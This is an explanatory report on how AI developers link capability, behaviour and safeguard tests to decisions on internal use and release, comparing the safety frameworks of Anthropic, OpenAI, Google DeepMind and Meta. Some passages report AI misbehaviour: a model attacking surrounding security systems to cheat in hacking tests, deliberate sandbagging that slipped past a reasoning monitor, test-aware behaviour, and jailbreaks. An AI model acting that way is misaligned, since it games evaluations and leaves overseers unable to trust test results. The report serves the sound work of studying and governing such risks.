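# How AI developers use test results to decide on internal use and public release

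## What a release gate is and which decisions it governs

Companies that develop large AI models test each new model before their staff, customers or the public may use it, and the results can delay or narrow a release. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that its model GPT-6 Astra might be able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help, and the company slowed work on the model. In September it released Astra with added safeguards and planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a group of testers at first.

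A release gate is a checkpoint where someone must review and accept a model's test results before the model goes into wider use. The most publicized gate is the one before public launch, but the first may come much earlier, before the company's ordinary employees can use the model.

### The parts of a gate

A release gate needs a test, a pass mark, a required safeguard, a decision-maker and a form of access. Astra's case clearly shows most of them.

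The test is an evaluation, a structured check of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) for writing attacks on known software flaws.

A pass mark is the score on one test that a developer takes as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The name is a little misleading, because a model that reaches the mark may be dangerous. The threshold is usually a description in words. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Deciding whether a benchmark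 score means that a model fits such a description takes judgement. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, singles out xAI and Magic as unusual for relying heavily on numerical scores instead.

A developer can also act before its judgement is firm. OpenAI first slowed Astra after concluding only that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the finding more than three weeks later.

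Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a capable model can do. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, using smaller programs called classifiers to scan requests and answers for danger, monitoring, restricting access, and securing the weights, which are the model's numerical parameters. A developer's safety framework is the published policy that links thresholds to safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

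At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer determines how a new model changes the company's published risk assessment. All of these people work for the company that developed the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

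### Forms of access

The decision-maker grants a form of access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and places all use inside the company under "fully closed". By 2026 developers had also begun to apply gates to a model's spread among their own staff, so the scale in this report starts with narrower access inside the company.

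During limited internal use, a small group of staff works with the model on the developer's own machines. At this stage the developer can in principle record every action the model takes, retrain it, or switch it off. In February 2026, Anthropic held its first 24-hour internal review of a model's behaviour before making an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely available to staff. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic describes the review in the model's system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes behaviour tests that could block internal use of OpenAI's model, followed by a period of restricted deployment.

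General internal use opens the model to most employees, often as an agent that writes and runs code. The developer keeps the same powers, but the model can reach far more of the developer's own systems. Using those powers also takes resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that page staff about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and every session in which a model used tools, so a developer that can monitor internal use may not always do so.

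The next group is vetted partners. Giving them access is the usual first step in staged access, where a developer opens a model to a few approved users and adds more later. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The developer still hosts the model, so it can log use, tighten the safeguards and revoke accounts. It is less sure who is using the model because, as Solaiman points out, approved users can share their screens or passwords. Staging also fails if the weights leak. Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

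The public uses the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' own software send requests to the model. The developer can still watch traffic, limit how much each customer uses, ban accounts, update the model and retire it. OpenAI set Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. It also runs monitors that can stop a task midway, though they sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The developer can't take back anything the model has already produced, so a banned customer would keep a working attack program obtained before the ban.

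Publishing the model's weights is the furthest step, because anyone can then run and alter the model on their own computers. Websites that host the files can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. The developer no longer sees how people use the model, and it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Users can trivially disable content filters and other external safeguards, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and further training of the model can remove the refusals trained into it. A decision to publish weights therefore has to rest on tests of what the model could do after hostile retraining. At every earlier step, the developer can correct some of its mistakes later.

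Real decisions are more detailed than these steps. OpenAI released Astra to the public and to vetted testers at the same time, with different functions open to each. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) list other settings a developer can adjust in response to test results, including the number of users, the tools the model can operate, how long it may act unsupervised and whether customers may train it further. They also expect evidence to build up as access widens, with each small deployment informing the next. For example, OpenAI modelled Astra's public monitoring on the system it had been running to monitor its own staff's use.

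### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Whatever the form of access, the decision-maker has to determine whether the model is capable of serious harm, whether it behaves as intended, and whether its safeguards hold.

Capability tests measure the most a model can do. Testers therefore use tools, careful prompting, more computing time or extra training to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. They often test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because a refusal would hide whether the model could have done the task. Behaviour tests measure what the model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. OpenAI gave Astra very hard or impossible hacking exercises in a simulated environment, where it could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Astra tried this in none of the tests, compared with 56% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The result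 is encouraging but limited, partly because a model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may act differently. OpenAI later added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Developers test safeguards by attacking them. In red teaming, people or automated attackers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards were meant to block. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its system card on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in public use, so the results measure only one of several layers of protection.

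A good answer to one question does not make up for a missing answer to another. A model that behaves well by its own standards may still write an attack for a criminal with a clever enough prompt. Filters aimed at criminals do little about a model that exceeds its authority while working for an honest engineer, and OpenAI treats misuse and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to harm that need separate defences. Developers can conclude little from a refusal rate until they know what the model could do with the requests that get through. An 8.5% failure rate is much more serious in a model that can discover new ways into a hardened system than in a weak one.

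Answers about capability also determine how strong the other answers need to be. If a new model is clearly weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, a developer can often stop there. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls this a relative capability assessment. A model that reaches a capability threshold usually requires stronger protection but isn't banned outright, which is why OpenAI could release Astra to the public even though it was the company's first Critical model. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

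But Shevlane and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable and badly aligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what its developer intended) could pose an extreme risk even in a restricted deployment, no matter how few people had access.

Developers decide whether a model is safe enough to release by comparing the remaining risk with the risk they will tolerate. Some measure the remaining risk as marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Developers can also be stricter than their written rules. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and judged catastrophic risk to be low, but kept it off general sale because of its hacking ability and said its policy had not required this. Approval of one model also does not carry over to its successor. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*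 (2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

### Why developers combine methods

Hybrid testing combines automated tests with expert assessment, human red teaming or human trials to reach one verdict. The term is not an established one, but the practice is common. Automated tests are cheap, and a developer can compare scores from the same test across every version of a model, but they cover only what their designers thought to include. Human-led testing takes longer and needs scarce expertise, but the Frontier Model Forum says it probes complex scenarios more deeply and gives evidence closer to real conditions. In an uplift study, for instance, people attempt a task with and without the model, and researchers measure how much the model helped.

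One test method was not enough to assess Astra. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that material from the test might have been in the training data. So OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did well again, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws that it had not been asked to look for. Experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, which is much closer to the wording of the Critical threshold than any percentage score is.

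Red-team findings can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they run, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A team can also miss problems, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist. The distinction between human and automated testing is becoming less clear, since OpenAI now uses AI attackers for much of its red teaming. But judgement has become more important as test scores have become less informative. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the ceiling of many of the company's most objective tests, which left it to rely on noisy trends and on staff impressions, which it called "inherently subjective".

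### History, 2019–2024

In 2019, before today's tests existed, OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator that is tiny by current standards, in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the delay to general precaution, because OpenAI did not know what the model could do. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview seven years later, it had test results showing that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

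Many of the procedures that link test results to decisions about use and release date from 2023. That May, Shevlane and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed testing for extreme risks during training as well as before release, and delaying or pausing a training run if the results were bad enough. They suggested that internal use might need testing too, and warned that developers could come to trust the tests too much. METR dates the first published safety framework to September 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one.

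## What developers' written policies require

The largest developers' safety frameworks each name a few kinds of catastrophe, describe how capable a model would have to be to help cause one, and list the safeguards the company expects to need at that point. They differ most in how much they leave to the judgement of the executives who receive the test results.

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because the document no longer fitted the systems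 it was building. Two weeks later OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework, which it had revised in April 2025. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of its policy, formerly called the Frontier AI Framework.

### Four frameworks compared

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meta (version 2) |
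|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; AI that evades human control | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks and large-scale fraud; loss of control |
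| What prompts an assessment | The calendar (every three to six months), or a model well beyond those already analysed | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold | Regular tests for early warning signs | A new frontier release, or better performance than Meta expected |
| What crossing a threshold requires | The safeguards Anthropic has planned for that threshold and a published account of the risk; no automatic halt | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too | Tighter security for the weights, and an approved safety case before release | High: safeguards that cut the risk to "moderate or lower" before deployment. Critical: limits on further development too |
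| Internal use | Covered, if the model could add significantly to certain risks | Covered for significant internal agents and for Critical models in development | Covered for large-scale use of models that reach the AI research thresholds | Covered, with summaries for the authorities "as appropriate" |
| Who decides, and who can object | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; staff can report breaches anonymously | The company's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse a decision | A corporate governance body, which must find the safety case adequate | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk; staff can report breaches anonymously |

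The risks a policy covers can matter as much as its strictness. None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, which helps explain why its policy did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. By contrast, Astra's hacking ability put it at the highest level of OpenAI's framework.

Meta's policy covers a risk only if it meets four criteria. Testers must be able to simulate a plausible path to the harm, the harm must be catastrophic, people must be unable to cause it today without general-purpose AI, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta handles gradual or partly reversible harms through its other review processes.

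For loss of control, Meta asks whether it could lose its means of control, starting with the ability to evaluate a model before deployment. It does not try to list the disasters that might follow. In one scenario, a model's performance in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use. In another, AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them. Meta thus treats a breakdown of testing as a danger in itself, whereas most thresholds are set on the assumption that the tests work.

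Anthropic and Meta also differ in what prompts an assessment. Meta predicts what a new model will be able to do by comparing it with a group of similar models, and runs more tests if a result exceeds the prediction. If a model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones, Meta also makes a preliminary assessment before trying it on a small percentage of its users. Anthropic mainly follows a schedule, publishing a risk report every three to six months that is not timed to new models. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

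A similar duty covers models that only employees use. If Anthropic itself determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. Meta promises to regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to "relevant authorities", but its framework doesn't require it to publish them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. These include sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for research, and behaviour tests and close monitoring for internal use.

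Insiders make the decisions at all four companies, so the arrangements for objecting matter. At Meta, reports of a breach reach the internal governance team and the two officers who approve deployments, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Anthropic gives staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer can go to a board member. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These arrangements are more useful to an employee who thinks the company has broken its policy than to one who thinks the executives followed the procedure but reached the wrong conclusion.

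Among the other developers, xAI comes closest to setting a simple pass mark. Under its August 2025 framework, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. Anyone with the test can check whether a model meets these limits, but they do not measure what the model is capable of. Microsoft first screens models with benchmarks, then assesses in more depth any that show signs of dangerous ability. If a model reaches one of Amazon's thresholds, Amazon commits not to release it until it has suitable safeguards.

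### Fixed thresholds and overall judgement

A framework can specify what a company must do when a model reaches a given threshold. Under Meta's framework, for example, the company may deploy a model at the High level only after it has implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Alternatively, a framework can require the company to weigh all the evidence, decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, and publish its argument.

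A fixed rule commits a company before it knows how inconvenient the rule will be, and outsiders can see whether the company followed it. Anthropic's first policy set such a rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would need, called AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

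Choosing tests and safeguards years ahead is difficult. Anthropic's change log shows that it loosened its original rules well before 2026. In October 2024, the company stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because they could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Instead, it required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped a required sixfold margin between the models it had tested and the threshold, because there was not enough scientific basis for a precise figure. It extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, having found that the shorter interval encouraged frequent testing over thorough testing.

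By February 2026, decisions about whether models had crossed the remaining thresholds relied heavily on opinion. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Fixed rules also contain words that someone must interpret. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. At its Critical level, Meta promises to protect the weights "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it does not attach to the less dangerous High level. Two careful people could apply such a rule to the same test results and disagree. The rule is still useful because it specifies which question the company must answer and what follows if the answer is yes.

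Each of Anthropic's risk reports must describe the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about its abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and record where the company departed from practices it described in the previous report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. Claude, the company's own model, also reviews the assessment. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these particular models received, and tests of how the models behave. On each argument alone, Anthropic rates misalignment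 as "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable if the arguments would fail for different reasons, but much less reasonable if a single problem, such as a model that hides its behaviour whenever it recognises a test, would undermine several at once. The report lists underestimated evaluation awareness among its limitations. Its format lets a reader find this weakness, which a table of test scores would not, but does not require the company to address it.

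### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) replaced it on 24 February with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. For each threshold, the new policy lists the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do. It also lists the safeguards it believes the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

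The two lists differ greatly. For automated research, the industry list calls for a strong argument that no group of users, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The argument would also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic's list commits the company to ambitious security research, full records of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and published progress reports. The company says it cannot by itself guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

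Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also gave the practical reason that prescribing exact controls for future models had proved too rigid.

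Anthropic replaced the old commitment with risk reports, a process for outside review, and a public Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals on which it grades its own progress. The goals are not binding, but some are specific enough to check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated attack system with several months of bounty results on its biological filters.

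In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This is a serious objection even if one accepts Anthropic's view of competition. A promise to stop is useful mainly when the company would lose a lot by stopping, and a company that withdraws its promise as that moment approaches gives people less reason to trust its next one.

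The timing also weakens Anthropic's case. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals went on, "has not yet arisen". The old policy also partly addressed that situation. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards, but only if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, and only if Anthropic publicly acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Under the new policy, Anthropic can proceed until the evidence about its rivals meets a specified condition.

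Anthropic's policy requires delay under two main conditions, both concerning models past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their overall protection, and delay until it does. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. A competitor that keeps its work secret could therefore prevent both commitments from taking effect.

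Anthropic can still choose to pause. Version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, made explicit that the company could stop development or deployment whenever it judged this appropriate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable but argued for slowing it (Amodei, 2026). That month he also announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Executives chose that pause and can reverse it, so it doesn't restore the earlier commitment.

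Amodei's essay also includes an argument that is in some tension with the February change. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and those companies then adopt it. If competition works that way, a commitment that one company makes alone can somewhat influence the others, but Anthropic's policy is based on the assumption that this influence is too weak to rely on.

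### One result from measurement to publication

Under the new procedure, Anthropic treats the threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, which is a demanding standard because improvements multiply. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make each unit of it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring a gain of nine times nine, or 81-fold. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must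 also seem likely to speed up further if it continues.

In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed the definition to exclude steady or slowing progress, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might continue without speeding up. The next risk report covered models as of 15 July, a week after the change took effect.

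That report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Under the policy, Anthropic's specialists use such a measurement to write a draft stating whether they believe the company has crossed the threshold and how much risk remains. Other staff then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.

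The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The decision doesn't normally need approval from the board or the Trust.

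Anthropic publishes the report within 30 days of the date it covers. It may remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but it must disclose each redaction. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so that people who had no part in the decision can challenge the public version. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, and it approves the reviewer.

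METR examined the August measurement as part of a wider study for which Anthropic shared private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from the private report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The figure is below the threshold of 2, but the baseline is itself an estimate, and a small change in it would put the figure above 2. Readers cannot easily settle the matter themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration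 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing with US financial regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy permits this because it covers acceleration that the company can "observe or expect". Counting expectations is reasonable because benchmark results come after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would act late. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a measurement, and the company did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

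Crossing the threshold triggered the safeguards Anthropic had planned for this level but did not require the company to stop. The safeguards include comprehensive records of AI development, which other AI systems search for security threats and for suspicious conduct by people or models. The policy's strongest conditions concerning competitors also became relevant. If Anthropic had clear evidence of a lasting lead over competitors, the policy would now require it to delay until it could argue that catastrophic risk was contained. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

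### Allowances for what competitors do

OpenAI's framework contains the most explicit clause on competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework was looser. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

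Even if Anthropic believes that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk, it can argue in its risk reports for going ahead because rivals' models would impose much of that risk anyway. It must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, and Anthropic must acknowledge the risk in absolute terms.

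The argument for these clauses is that without them, a policy could require restrictions that burden users and prevent very little harm. Suppose criminals can get an unprotected model that writes cyberattacks as well as the developer's own. Blocking the same requests on the developer's model then protects few people, but it still inconveniences security researchers and other honest users, some of whom may move to the less careful developer.

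One objection to measuring a model's risk against competitors' models is that every release changes the starting point for the next. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that this approach could let standards weaken collectively over time. Each company could show that it had added little risk while the total kept growing. The comparison is also difficult because a developer knows its rivals' safeguards mostly from what they publish. A second source can matter to criminals even when one already exists, because it may be cheaper or easier to use, or remain available after they lose access to the first.

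OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor partly addresses this problem because it keeps the company above the lowest standard on the market. But the competitor's standard still determines how far OpenAI may relax its own. Anthropic's approval rule slows the decision and makes more people responsible for it, but sets no minimum. Meta uses a different baseline to decide which catastrophes belong in its framework. It compares what people can do with the model to what they could do without general-purpose AI, so a rival's careless release does not remove a danger from the list. The exception is one route to Meta's Critical level, which requires that the model "uniquely enable" an attack. That phrase might exclude a model if others are equally capable.

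### How outsiders grade the policies

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the 2024 Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible. They gave each company a score on each criterion, with supporting quotations.

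Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, and the researchers accept that a young field may fall short of it. Even so, a company that adopted the best practice already in any AI developer's written policy for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap is widest in governance, where the median company scored 20% and a company that copied the best practices would score 75%. Companies could close much of this gap without scientific advances. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25%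 on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on plans for finding dangers they had not already listed.

The study appeared in December 2025, so Anthropic's 34% score is for the policy that the company replaced two months later. The new policy would probably score higher on reporting and outside review and lower on commitments made in advance. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Anthropic does publish marked-up copies of most revisions, along with its reasons, so readers can judge those changes.

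The AI Safety Index, published by the advocacy organisation Future of Life Institute, is broader. Its expert reviewers grade companies' safety practices in six areas, including the framework. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Anthropic ranks at or near the top in both the Index and SaferAI's ratings, but no company comes close to a good mark in either. Readers can use SaferAI's ratings, but not the Index's letter grades, to identify which clause of a policy is weak. SaferAI's ratings measure whether a company has written a commitment down, and the researchers caution that this differs from the quality of the commitment and from what the company does.

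Developers do not always follow their written policies exactly, and readers cannot detect lapses from the policy alone. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The delay was trivial, but weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal.

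Outsiders have had trouble establishing even who does the work at OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework did not change during the dispute, so its grade would have been the same whichever account was right.

Anthropic's policy now requires an outside reviewer to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The review does not cover whether the company made the right decisions.

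## Capability tests: automated benchmarks and expert assessment

Before a company can apply its safety framework, it has to find out whether the model has reached a capability threshold. Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is easier than showing that it lacks one. A single working attack proves that the model can write such an attack, but a model that fails a hundred times might still succeed if the testers used different tools or kept trying.

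Developers therefore begin by eliciting the best performance they can get from the model. They compare it with a pass mark, preferably one they chose before the test. If the model falls well short, they conclude that it has not reached the threshold. If it reaches the mark, or comes too close to rule out that it has reached the threshold, they treat it as having done so and either add safeguards or run harder tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may favour extra testing when in doubt because missing a harmful ability is worse than testing a harmless model again.

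More realistic tests take longer. Comparing a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks takes days. Testing for a particular obstacle, such as an untrained person's lack of laboratory skill, takes a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating most of a threat with human participants takes too much time and money for developers to do it for every model.

### Getting the best performance out of a model

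Testers try to match what a real attacker could achieve with the model. They may give it internet access, debugging tools, more computing time or copies of itself to work with. If they skip this step, a low score may only reflect a bad prompt. OpenAI tried several methods with Astra but still describes its capability results as a lower bound, since better prompting, longer runs or further training could bring out more capability.

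A model's test result can depend on how many attempts it gets. SRE-Bench measures whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. On ten long hacking scenarios from Irregular, an AI security firm, Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. For hacking, succeeding at least once in several attempts matters more, because an attacker who can see at once whether an attack has worked can try again. First-attempt accuracy is probably the better guide for laboratory work, where each failed experiment uses up time and materials.

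Refusals can also hide what a model knows. OpenAI has a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that biologists mostly learn by doing the work. Astra scored 63.33%, below the pass mark of 80%, but it had declined to answer about a quarter of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper bound, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions, which here would give about 86%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company counted refusals as wrong on three of its biology tests. By that method, Astra would have stayed below the pass mark. Reflection AI publishes its model's weights, so people could train the model not to refuse, and the company's method could understate what the retrained model can do.

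Using a helpful-only model avoids most of this problem, but it does not help if a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the sandbagged answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags of its own accord. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

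Even a thorough test goes out of date, because people often find better ways to use a model in the months after its release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests allowing for such improvements when judging a result, or treating the result as valid only for a limited time.

### How developers choose pass marks

In biology, developers often start from how well human experts perform. If a novice with a model still does much worse than an expert on an essential task, that task probably remains an obstacle. Developers can also calibrate a benchmark against a realistic trial with people, if one exists, or rely on specialists' judgement and add a safety margin.

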